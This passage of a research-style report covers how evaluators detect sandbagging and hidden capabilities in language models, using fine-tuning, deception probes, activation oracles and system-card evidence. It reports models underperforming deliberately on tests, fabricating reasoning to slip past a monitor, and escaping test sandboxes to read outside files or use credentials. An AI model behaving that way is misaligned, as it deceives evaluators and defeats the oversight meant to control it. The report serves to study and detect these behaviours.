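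*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how both sides could be partly right. A long solution succeeds only if every step is correct, so small improvements in per-step accuracy compound. If a model gets each step right 70% of the time, its chance of completing 20 steps is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%, and it would probably fail on all of 256 attempts. If RL raises per-step accuracy to 95%, the chance rises to about 36%. The model can then solve problems it almost never solved before, even though RL hasn't taught it any new kind of step.

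An evaluator can check whether a model already has an ability by giving it many attempts at a problem before starting RL. If the model sometimes solves the problem by sound reasoning, RL didn't teach it how. If it never does, it may lack the ability, show it very rarely or be deliberately withholding it.

Comparing the results problem by problem is also useful. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting which problems the original model solved and the trained model no longer does. An evaluator who tests only the trained model could miss those abilities, so it makes sense to count a problem as solvable if either model solves it.

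### Checking where a gain came from

A learning curve shows how the score changes with the amount of training. An evaluator could train separate copies of the model on 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 examples, keeping the other settings the same. A large jump after one or a few examples, with little improvement after that, suggests that the model already had the ability. A skill made up of many separate pieces should take more examples to learn. If a task depends on 100 facts and each example teaches one of them at random, the model needs about 520 examples on average to see all 100.

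An early jump in performance makes it unlikely that the training taught a broad skill, provided the examples don't give away the other answers. But the model may only have been confused about the format. A slow rise is even less conclusive, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred examples to unlock the ability to answer multiple-choice questions in models they knew were hiding it.

The evaluator can also give the same training to a similar model that isn't hiding anything. If the suspected model gains 35 points and the comparison model gains 22, the training would probably have added about 22 points even if the suspected model were hiding nothing, which leaves 13 unexplained. Evaluators would need several comparison models to know how much such gains normally vary.

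The obvious comparison for Oak is the model it was made from, but someone evaluating a leading developer's new model may have no similar model that they know to be honest. In the contest, the team looking for sandbaggers had only a much smaller model to compare with, and honest models differed in how much they gained. Even with a good match, a 13-point difference wouldn't prove sandbagging, because one honest model may have more unused ability than another.

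The most direct way to check whether training taught a skill is to train the model on one task and test for transfer to another that shares no content with it. After training on a single graduate-level science question, Cedar scored 17 points higher on the hacking puzzles and 41 points higher at tic-tac-toe, where it reached 100%. The science question contained no winning moves, so the model must have already known how to play. Training on the tic-tac-toe transcript did little to raise its other scores.

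A lack of transfer doesn't show that an ability is missing. Training Oak on a reasoning problem didn't change its hacking score, even though the password could raise that score by 13 points. Oak underperformed only on hacking, so training it to perform at its full ability on another subject didn't help. Transfer can also occur in a model that isn't deliberately underperforming. One such model, the small reference model, gained as much on one group of reasoning tasks from a programming example as from a reasoning example.

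## What a signal in the activations shows

Signals in the activations are as hard to attribute as a higher score after training, which can come from hidden ability or from new learning. An auditor may find a pattern that appears in every sandbagging model they test and in none of the honest ones. The pattern might be part of how those models withhold an ability. But it might come from the wording of the prompt or from the fine-tuning that produced the models, and then it would be little help in detecting sandbagging in a new model.

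### How a deception probe works

A linear probe for deception gives each text the score

s = w·h + b

where h is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Researchers choose w and b so that 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) comes out close to 1 for texts they have labelled deceptive and close to 0 for honest ones. They then keep w and b fixed and test the probe on new texts.

*Telling FIBS*, by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), uses a training set of 163,016 transcripts. Many end with a question about an earlier answer, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a yes or no reply. The earlier answer and the reply can each be honest or deceptive, and all four combinations occur, so a probe can't find the lies just by looking for the word "yes" or for a false earlier answer.

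The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC (often shortened to AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive text scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Suppose three deceptive texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The deceptive text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on how the texts are ranked, so an auditor still has to choose a threshold above which to flag a text as deceptive. If the threshold is too low, even a probe with a perfect AUROC can give many false alarms.

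*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) reports some of the strongest results. Its probes separated deceptive from honest responses with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999 on tests that included sandbagging, according to *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal et al., 2026).

Early work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was also encouraging. When UK AISI told a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to sandbag on simple tasks, deception probes did consistently well. A second AI model that looked for sandbagging in the text seemed to get worse as the tasks became harder. But both methods did worse with Llama-3.3-70B on hacking puzzles. UK AISI concluded that its simple baseline methods left much room for improvement. Taylor and colleagues found probes promising in their contest but vulnerable when applied naively.

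In many of these tests, the prompt tells the model to underperform, or the model writes that it will. A probe could succeed by picking up the meaning of those words. Soopal and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Boxo and colleagues in which the AUROC of sandbagging probes fell from 0.94 to 0.57, close to chance, on models that never stated their intention in the text. The lower figure matters more because an auditor has little need for a probe when a model states its intention.

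### What a probe has to beat

Researchers who study grammar in language models met a similar problem years earlier. A probe might identify nouns and verbs from a model's activations even if the model does not represent grammar, because the probe could have memorised which words are usually nouns.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the labels had nothing to do with grammar, the probe could succeed only by memorising words. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

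selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe predicted parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random labels with 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more complex probe scored 97.3% on parts of speech but also 92.8% on the random labels, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its high accuracy on parts of speech was therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo.

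*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task always gives it the same label. This makes the control an unnatural task that pure memorisation solves best.

Soopal and colleagues draw from Hewitt and Liang's work the broader rule that a probe is informative only if it beats a control that keeps everything except the property in question. For a fine-tuned sandbagging model, the control should be a model that had the same kind of fine-tuning but doesn't sandbag.

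### A perfect score and a 99% false-alarm rate

Soopal and colleagues ran this comparison on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. Their sandbagging version did badly on school mathematics problems when the prompt included a notice that an outside auditor was testing it. In one run, its accuracy was 50.5% without the notice and 2.0% with it, while its general-knowledge score barely changed. A probe distinguished this model from the original Qwen2.5-3B with an AUC of 1.000 on three fresh samples of 200 questions.

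They then tried the same kind of probe on two harmless fine-tuned models that had learned to answer correctly. It flagged 99.0% of the examples from one and 99.5% from the other, so it had learned to recognise fine-tuning.

Bayes' rule shows how little such a flag is worth:

odds of sandbagging after a flag = odds before × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a fine-tuned model is sandbagging, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the probe flags 99% of examples from sandbagging models and 99% of those from harmless fine-tuned models, the ratio of the two rates is 1, so a flag leaves the odds at 1 to 9 and the probability at 10%. If the probe flagged only 1% of examples from harmless fine-tuned models, the ratio would be 99, and a flag would raise the odds to 11 to 1 and the probability to about 92%.

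Auditors need to measure the probe's false-alarm rate on fine-tuned models that have no hidden capability, because developers fine-tune nearly every model they release. The probe looks perfect when the comparison is the original Qwen2.5-3B, but it may be detecting only that a model has been fine-tuned, which an auditor usually knows already. Testing the same model on more questions doesn't help, since the trace of fine-tuning is there every time.

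One remedy is to train the probe to tell the sandbagging model from a matched harmless one. This worked within a single pair of models, with an AUC of 1.000 and false alarms on at most 1.5% of examples, but the probe failed on new pairs. Soopal and colleagues made three more pairs in the same way from different random starting points, and the probe's AUC on them was 0.158, 0.128 and 0.489. On the first two, it mostly ranked the harmless model as more suspicious.

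Training on several pairs helped somewhat. The researchers made five pairs, trained a probe on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this for each pair. They had decided in advance that a probe would pass if its AUC was at least 0.9 and it gave false alarms on at most 10% of examples, and that the method needed four passes out of five. Only one probe passed, and the false-alarm rate reached 65.5% on one pair. At that rate, a flag would raise a 10% suspicion to only about 15%, even with perfect detection. When the researchers added two more kinds of harmless model to the training, two probes passed.

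One of the harmless models changed only the format of its answers when given the notice about an audit. Two of the four probes tried on it flagged those answers. A probe can evidently react to a change in behaviour during an audit even if the model isn't withholding anything.

The test put the probes at a slight disadvantage because one of the five supposed sandbaggers hadn't learned to sandbag, since the notice lowered its accuracy by only 4 points. Missing that model shouldn't count against a probe, and the probes for the other pairs were trained on it as an example of sandbagging. The probes still failed on at least two of the four working pairs with the extra controls. The main probe tests also covered only one small model and one subject, so more varied training data might produce a better probe.

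A statistical check of the answers' text was no more reliable. It worked almost perfectly at first but was little better than chance after two rounds of retraining. Fine-tuning on 50 correct solutions without the audit notice also failed to elicit the capability, as accuracy with the notice present went from 4% to 1%. In a small earlier test on another model, the same approach failed, but training on examples that included the notice raised accuracy from 4% to 24%.

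### Comparing lies and honest denials in one model

An auditor can avoid the fine-tuning problem by comparing statements from the same model. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this with eight models trained, by them or by other researchers, to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They asked each model about its real goal and about goals it didn't have. Each model's false and honest denials came after the same fine-tuning, so a general trace of fine-tuning couldn't distinguish them.

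They also compared two models that both denied the same goal, though only one was lying. The probe distinguished them with an AUC of 0.995 even though the transcripts had the same structure, so the words of the denial couldn't account for the result.

AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 for two that concealed an assumption about the user's gender. It was lowest, at 0.63, for the model trained to sandbag in mathematics.

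Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was working properly and that this model may not have believed it had the goal when they asked. When they put an example of the hidden behaviour into its context, the probe's AUC rose to 0.93. That fits their explanation, but the example also made the model's denial contradict something in the transcript, and the probe had mostly learned to detect such contradictions. An auditor who already had an example of the sandbagging would also need the probe much less.

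The researchers also tried a simpler method, comparing the probabilities the model gave to admitting and to denying that it had lied. Across the eight models, the median AUC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for one of their best probes. The probe did better in some other tests, but for hidden goals it added little to what the model's output probabilities already showed.

Another of the eight models recommended a fictional cloud provider to business customers and denied doing so. When the prompt described the user as a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. When the prompt described the user as having a free account, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials at the same false-alarm rate. By the formula above, a flag in that setting provides no evidence. A clean result therefore applies only to the conditions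 in which the auditor ran the probe.

A lie detector picks out statements that the model represents as false, so even a perfect one wouldn't measure ability directly. A model could represent its answer as false without being able to produce the right one, and a model that had learned to fail out of habit might not represent its answer as false.

### Traces of the training itself

Fine-tuning can leave traces that show what the training was about. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 model organisms with the models they were made from. They gave both versions 10,000 random passages unrelated to the fine-tuning, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and averaged the differences over the first five tokens of each passage.

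The researchers translated these average differences into words and also added them to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what it would write. One model had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. Its average difference translated into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With that difference added to its activations, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista with something about a cat café. An AI agent with access to such results was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

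This is useful to an auditor who has the original model for comparison. It also makes good results on model organisms less impressive, because a method may succeed by finding an incidental trace of narrow training. The researchers suspect a form of overfitting, in which the model learns an idea common to all the training examples and applies it everywhere. When they mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, most of the trace disappeared, although some models then learned the intended behaviour less well.

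### Asking another model what the activations mean

A probe answers only the question its makers trained it to answer. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers ordinary questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder symbols in the oracle's prompt, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". As the oracle reads a placeholder, they change its own activations h to

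h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

where v is a list of activations from the model under study and ‖ ‖ is the length of such a list. The scaling gives the added part the same length as the oracle's own activations.

The oracle learns from about a million examples. Some are questions about the instructions a model received, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest the oracle must give the words that came just before or after the activations. Karvonen and colleagues then tested oracles on models with secrets, including some that gave hints about a secret word but never said it. With these models, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the model's internals.

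So the oracle was usually wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often answers even when its confidence is low. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues gave an AI investigator tools for finding hidden behaviours in 56 models. Oracles were among the most helpful of the tools that examined the models' internals, and they improved on ordinary chatting for 8 of 14 behaviours. But the most successful tool used only text. A second model wrote many openings for the target model to continue, which raised the investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%.

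Agarwal and Agarwal (2026) state their main finding in their title, *Activation Oracles Detect Prompt-Induced but Not Fine-Tuned Sandbagging in Language Models*. Soopal and colleagues report a weak signal on a fine-tuned sandbagger, but say that without a matched honest model nobody could tell whether it came from the sandbagging or the fine-tuning. The difference in detection makes sense because a prompted sandbagger has an instruction to fail in its context, and oracles train on questions about such instructions, while a fine-tuned sandbagger may have no instruction for the oracle to find.

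When an oracle doesn't mention something, that isn't good evidence that it is absent from the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes oracles that could no longer name a particular concept after fine-tuning, although a linear probe could still find the concept in the oracles' own activations. The oracles were usually confident in their wrong answers.

### Information a model can't put to use

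A model may be unable to give the right answers even when a probe passes every control and reliably reads those answers from its activations. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) compared the factual knowledge that models hold internally with what they express. Models consistently held more than they expressed, though the size of the gap varied. In the extreme case, a model had perfect internal knowledge of an answer but was very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated attempts.

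Such a model isn't sandbagging in the sense of underperforming strategically. Whether it has a hidden capability depends on the definition. Greenblatt and colleagues' definition requires some reasonable prompt that brings the ability out, and there may be none. But someone with the weights could use a probe to choose between possible answers, and fine-tuning might teach the model to state what it already represents. An evaluator worried about misuse of published weights would therefore count the information as a risk whether or not it meets the definition.

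A list of facts is also the easiest case. A probe that can pick the right answer out of four can't write a working program, and the activations might encode that a program has a bug even if the model can't fix it. To show that a model can use what a probe has found, an auditor has to get the model to act on it, for example with an edit like grafting or with a little training.

A model can also state facts that an auditor would miss by examining its activations. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 fictional people. The models answered open-ended questions about these people correctly more than 80% of the time, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. Oracles for the open models recovered only about 14% of the facts from activations on a sentence containing the person's name.

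### Using training to build a better comparison

Many of these problems come from the lack of a suitable honest model to compare with. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, propose making one:

1. Take a public model that is presumably clean. It doesn't have to be the one the suspect was made from.
2. Fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's as closely as possible.
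3. Give both models a wide range of new prompts and add up the differences between their activations across the layers.

The reference model learns to imitate how the suspect handles ordinary requests, including the general effects of its fine-tuning. It cannot learn a behaviour that those requests never trigger, so the two models should differ most where the suspect does something unusual. The auditor doesn't need a password or any examples of sandbagging.

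Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts and ranked the groups by how much the two models differed. They scored each ranking with nDCG, which is 1 if the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first and falls as they move down the list. If only one group is relevant, ranking it third gives a score of 0.5. The table shows the results for two measures of difference, one based on the distance between the activations and the other only on their direction.

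| Model and behaviour | Distance | Direction | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, sandbagging | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| OLMo, cheating on coding tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5, political censorship | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek, political censorship | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The password-locked Gemma-2 model answered multiple-choice questions almost at random without its password. As a group, prompts in multiple-choice format stood out from ordinary prompts by 11 to 13 standard deviations. An auditor could have noticed this without reading any of the model's answers.

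The results were much weaker for Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek, which are ordinary released models. None of DeepSeek's relevant groups reached the top ten. Both tests were about censorship, so they don't show how well the method would find sandbagging in a released model. All the models had between 7 and 9 billion weights.

The method also doesn't fully avoid the problem that Soopal and colleagues found. A harmless model with special training on multiple-choice questions might also stand out on those questions. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the OLMo model, where they can't easily separate a disposition to cheat from the effects of training that concentrated on graded tasks. If a model sandbags on something common in ordinary prompts, the reference model will learn to do the same, and the difference between the two will disappear.

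The auditor gets a ranked list of places where the suspect model behaves unusually, which is a good starting point for fine-tuning elicitation. Because it is impossible to train a model on every possible task, the auditor can train it on the few kinds of question at the top of the list. For the Gemma-2 model, the list would have pointed to multiple-choice questions, and fine-tuning on a few hundred correct answers might then have been enough to find out how well it could really do.

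## Whether results from purpose-built models hold for deployed ones

Haselhorst and colleagues' method worked far better on a password-locked model than on DeepSeek, which the public uses, though the hidden behaviours also differed. Nearly all the evidence on hidden capabilities comes from models that researchers trained or told to hide something. Researchers still have no well-documented case of a deployed model hiding a dangerous ability without being trained or told to, so they cannot test the methods on one.

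### Reflexes and strategies

A password-locked model underperforms by something like a reflex, regardless of the consequences of a high score. Training it on a few correct answers directly counters that reflex, which may be why the reflex is so easy to remove.

A model that reasons about when to underperform might keep doing so after the same training. It could decide that good answers are safe during training and give them there. Its loss would then be as low as an honest model's, so gradient descent would have almost nothing to correct. Ryd and colleagues saw a mild version of this when their model had clues about whether it was in training or deployment.

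The internal methods may transfer even less well. Le and colleagues found that a direction taken from prompted sandbagging recovered nothing in models with a trained lock. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model that develops sandbagging on its own would use the same direction as a prompted or a trained one. Narrow fine-tuning also leaves traces in the activations, which a deployed model might lack because its training is much more varied.

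On the other hand, underperforming as a strategy takes more steps than doing it by reflex, and each step can fail or expose the model. The model has to notice the test, work out what a high score would lead to, decide how badly to do, and keep this up over hundreds of questions. Nobody has trained it to do this, whereas Jang and colleagues went through many rounds of work to get models that held back reliably.

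Consistency alone could be a problem for such a model. Suppose it decides afresh on each attempt and holds back 95% of the time. If an evaluator gives it 16 attempts at a programming task it can do, the chance of at least one honest attempt is

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56

For a reflex that holds 99.9% of the time, the chance is under 2%. An evaluator who repeats the test might therefore catch the reasoning model and miss the one with the reflex. This assumes that the reasoning model's decision varies between runs, but a model with a settled goal might make the same decision every time.

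Sandbagging on instruction can be crude. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three small models on 2,000 ten-option exam questions, with and without an instruction to underperform. Only Llama-3-8B clearly complied, with its accuracy falling from 38.0% to 21.7%. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points for Qwen-2.5-7B and 2.5 points for Phi-3.5-mini.

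When sandbagging, Llama-3-8B mostly chose the same few letters, and it chose E 51% of the time. It doesn't seem to have worked out the right answers and avoided them. Cacioli then rotated the options so that the correct answers moved to different letters. The sandbagging model's accuracy was 4.3% when the correct answer was A and 72.1% when it was E, which is far higher than its accuracy when not sandbagging.

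An auditor could spot this from the outputs alone with a measure called normalised entropy:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₁₀ ln p₁₀) / ln 10

where p₁ to p₁₀ are the shares of answers that go to each letter. H is 1 if the model uses all ten letters equally and 0 if it always picks the same one. Under the instruction, it fell from 0.972 to 0.681. Cacioli warns that the test may become less useful as models become more sophisticated, because a model that knew the answer and picked a plausible wrong one would leave no such pattern. A detector that does well on small, obedient models could therefore fail on the ones that matter most.

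Catching a strategy also depends on being able to read the model's reasoning. Cacioli cites a 2025 study in which a monitor read leading models' reasoning, and between 16% and 36% of the time the models sandbagged without alerting it by making up false reasoning. The argument that a scheming model would be easier to catch was stronger when models couldn't control what they wrote while thinking.

### Underperformance that nobody trained

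*AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) showed that leading models of the time could do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while keeping their general scores. The researchers had told some models to do this and trained others to, so the study couldn't show that models would do it on their own.

Later that year, Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests models for scheming, removed the instruction in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. In the paper's experiment with the model whose goal was to advance mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus underperformed even when the prompt gave them no goal.

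This is evidence that models can sandbag without being trained to, and Tice and colleagues found something similar in Mistral Large. But both experiments put the incentive in a file that the model was bound to read. In deployment, a model would have to find or infer the incentive itself. Jang and colleagues tested something closer to this by making models search through files for the incentive, and in some attempts the models still appeared to underperform deliberately.

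Since then, most evidence about the strongest models has come from system cards, the reports developers publish on a new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's February 2026 card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, reported occasional sandbagging. Anthropic's cards have been more reassuring. Anthropic looked for sandbagging in about 1,000 evaluation transcripts for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz's review of that model's card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that monitoring found no sandbagging.

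How strongly a review that finds no sandbagging suggests that it is rare depends on the number of transcripts and on how reliably the reviewer recognises sandbagging. If a fraction r of transcripts contained sandbagging and the reviewer recognised every case, the chance of finding none in 1,000 transcripts would be (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰. This drops below 5% once r reaches about 0.3%, so a reviewer who found none could be fairly confident that the true rate was lower. If the reviewer recognises only one case in ten, the limit rises to about 3%. Skilled sandbagging looks like an honest mistake, so nobody knows how often reviewers would recognise it.

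Tests of Mythos 5.1 also give some reason to doubt that rate. Anthropic found that the model was among the most capable it had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### Knowing that it is a test

Strategic sandbagging requires a model to suspect that it is being tested. The cards measure this mostly by counting how often the model says so, and the counts don't all move the same way:

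- Claude Opus 4.8 voiced more suspicion than Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos, but one of Anthropic's automated measures pointed the other way, as Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, reports. Anthropic believed that the automated measure was wrong.
- Mythos 5.1 was in line with earlier models on this measure, in an audit of about 4,100 investigations per model.
- Its successor, released in November 2026, voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).
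- OpenAI's November card says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more awareness of evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

The newest model from each company thus seems more suspicious of tests than its predecessor. The count is hard to interpret because it rises if a model suspects more tests or if it mentions its suspicions more often. A model that learned not to mention them would look less aware. In its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The report also says that a misaligned model might score low on a test to improve its chances of being deployed or to face less monitoring.

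A model's awareness that it is being tested is, on its own, weak evidence of sandbagging. People know when they are sitting an exam and usually try harder. In Anthropic's own analysis, Mythos 5.1 sometimes seemed to recognise a fake environment that offered it a chance to do something unauthorised, and did it anyway. But awareness does rule out the argument that a low score must be honest because the model didn't know it was being tested.

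### Models without refusals

Developers rely most on a simpler method than fine-tuning on the task or examining the internals, which is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model that lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. This addresses the most common reason for a low score on a dangerous task, which is refusal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a test on such a version. Anthropic also gives outside testers versions with and without this training.

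A helpful-only model can still sandbag. Removing refusals gets a model to answer, but the answer may not be the best it can do. If the model has its own reasons for scoring low, it would give a poor answer where the ordinary model would refuse.

Operational problems can also lower a model's score without any deception. Anthropic had expert teams attempt biological tasks with the help of Mythos 5.2, the November model, and the teams reported significant operational problems. Anthropic attributed these partly to the product and its tools, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

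### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

The best-known example of a developer using fine-tuning elicitation for a release decision is OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI was about to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Once it had done so, anyone could fine-tune the model, and OpenAI could never withdraw it. The team therefore tried to do what a capable attacker would do, in two areas:

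- In biology, it used RL to train the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, and let it browse the web.
- In cybersecurity, it used RL to train the model to solve hacking puzzles in an environment where it could write and run code.

The team also trained the model to stop refusing requests. Even so, the fine-tuned model did worse than o3. OpenAI offered o3 only through its own service and had rated it below its "High" risk level in both areas. Compared with other open models, the fine-tuned model may have been slightly better at biology but didn't advance the state of the art by much. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

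This is a sound way to estimate misuse, because it gives the evaluator the same powers as the attacker. The result still depends on OpenAI's skill and budget, and a better team or newer methods could get further with the same weights.

The result is much weaker evidence about sandbagging, because an exploration-hacking model could have scored low after the same procedure. Nobody had any particular reason to suspect gpt-oss-120b of exploration hacking, but for a more capable model, the reinforcement learning would need to be combined with supervised fine-tuning on good examples.

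### What developers read from activations

The Mythos 5.1 card describes the most developed use of activations in a release assessment. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that takes a model's activations at one point in a text and explains them in ordinary words. An investigator based on Claude read transcripts with this tool and looked for places where the model's internal state differed from what it had written. Another round of analysis sorted the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them.

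Some of the patterns concern tests. In a simulated conversation about emotional support, the readouts described a graded evaluation, although neither the prompts nor the model's replies mentioned graders. In other cases, the model seemed to believe that someone was testing it, never said so and behaved well. In others, it reasoned at length about whether to do something harmful, although the readout suggested that it had already decided to. If that last reading is right, a model's reasoning is a less reliable guide to its strategy.

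Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns indicated significant misalignment. It is hard to estimate how often the patterns occur, because most of the transcripts came from an early snapshot of the model and monitoring had already flagged them as concerning. The readouts can also be wrong. Activation oracles, which do a similar job, often gave wrong answers.

None of the ten patterns that Anthropic lists is a model withholding an ability. The analysis looked for gaps between what the model represents and what it says. Such a gap might reveal an intention to underperform, but it wouldn't show how well the model could have done. Developers use training and helpful-only versions to estimate ability, and activations to check whether behaviour in tests can be trusted.

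### Who can use which method

Outside evaluators often can't choose between the methods because they lack the necessary access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs, from white-box access to the weights, activations and gradients. It also describes "outside-the-box" access to information such as the training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

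Their main point is that failing to find a problem by prompting alone says little. An auditor with white-box access can use gradients to search for prompts, fine-tune the model and look for the cause of a behaviour. For hidden capabilities, the differences look like this:

| Access | What an evaluator can do | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Prompting, repeated attempts, statistics such as entropy | Any customer |
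| A fine-tuning service | SFT and sometimes RL, on data the developer may screen | Customers, for the models the developer chooses to offer |
| A helpful-only version | Capability tests without refusals | The developer and selected testers |
| Weights | Noise, probes, grafting, any kind of fine-tuning | The developer, or everyone if it publishes them |

A fine-tuning service is of limited use here because the developer may refuse to train on examples about weapons, which are the ones an evaluator needs. The evaluator could train on harmless subjects and hope that the effect spreads, as it did in Cedar, but it doesn't spread in a model like Oak that sandbags on only one subject.

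Casper and colleagues don't think developers have to give auditors the weights. Auditors could work on the developer's premises, or through an interface that runs their experiments and returns only the results. The interface would be enough for most of the methods. Grafting, for example, needs only recorded activations and one edit while the model runs.

Several outside groups now test leading models before release. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested Anthropic's November model, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on alignment tests by the UK institute and Apollo Research. Outside testers don't necessarily get a model's weights or its final version. METR, for instance, tested an early version of the Anthropic model, so its findings apply to the released model only to the extent that later training didn't change the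 relevant behaviour.

European rules push developers towards giving more access. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, signatories should use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises both under-elicitation and deception by the model during tests, such as sandbagging. The listed methods include fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and more computing time, and evaluators should match the efforts of people who might misuse the model.

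The Code also says that evaluation teams should have adequate access, which can include activations, gradients and the model version with the fewest safeguards. It says independent outside evaluators should generally take part, but allows exceptions, for example if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if the developer can't find anyone qualified. Anthropic lists the Code among the regimes its compliance framework covers.

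The Code favours elicitation training but doesn't specify how much is enough. A developer could fine-tune on four examples and report that it had used fine-tuning, though Niyigaba and colleagues' results suggest that this might give a lower score than a good prompt. It would help if developers had to report the number of examples, the share of RL groups with mixed rewards, and whether any prompt scored higher than the trained model.

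### Costs and dangers

A developer can train an adapter on a few hundred examples with little computing. Tice and colleagues' noise test needs no training, but it repeats the evaluation about 500 times. That is manageable for a multiple-choice quiz. If one run of a hacking evaluation takes six hours, 500 runs take 3,000 hours of computing, though many can run in parallel. Probes take little computing to run, but building the matched honest models needed to test whether they work takes more.

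The main difficulty in fine-tuning is getting good examples. An expert has to write or check them, and for dangerous subjects the finished set is sensitive because it contains worked solutions.

The trained model is more dangerous still. If the elicitation succeeds, the evaluator has a copy that does the dangerous task well and doesn't refuse. A thief who stole it would be spared the work of producing it. The risk is greatest when the original weights are public. The smallest adapter for a model with 8 billion weights has about 3 million numbers, and at two bytes each it takes up

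3,000,000 × 2 bytes = 6 megabytes

Anyone could email a file of that size, and the recipient could combine it with the public weights, though an adapter for a secret model is useless without that model. Evaluators therefore need to guard the training data, the adapter and the trained copy at least as carefully as the original, and delete all three once they no longer need them.

Running the tests can itself be dangerous. During an outside test of Mythos 5.1, the model used a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it, to read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low-severity. Anthropic also ran more than 1,800 scenarios for the November model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most tasks were impossible without escaping. Help Net Security reports that the model used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos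 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. RL makes this harder to manage because it rewards whatever works, so if escaping the sandbox is the easiest way to solve a hacking task, training on that task will teach the model to escape.

Internals-based auditing usually doesn't make the model more dangerous, although an edit that unlocks an ability is as sensitive as an adapter that does so. The larger risk comes from giving people access to the weights. A false alarm can also delay a harmless model and take weeks to investigate, while an unfounded all-clear can lead to the deployment of a dangerous one.

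### What would settle the question

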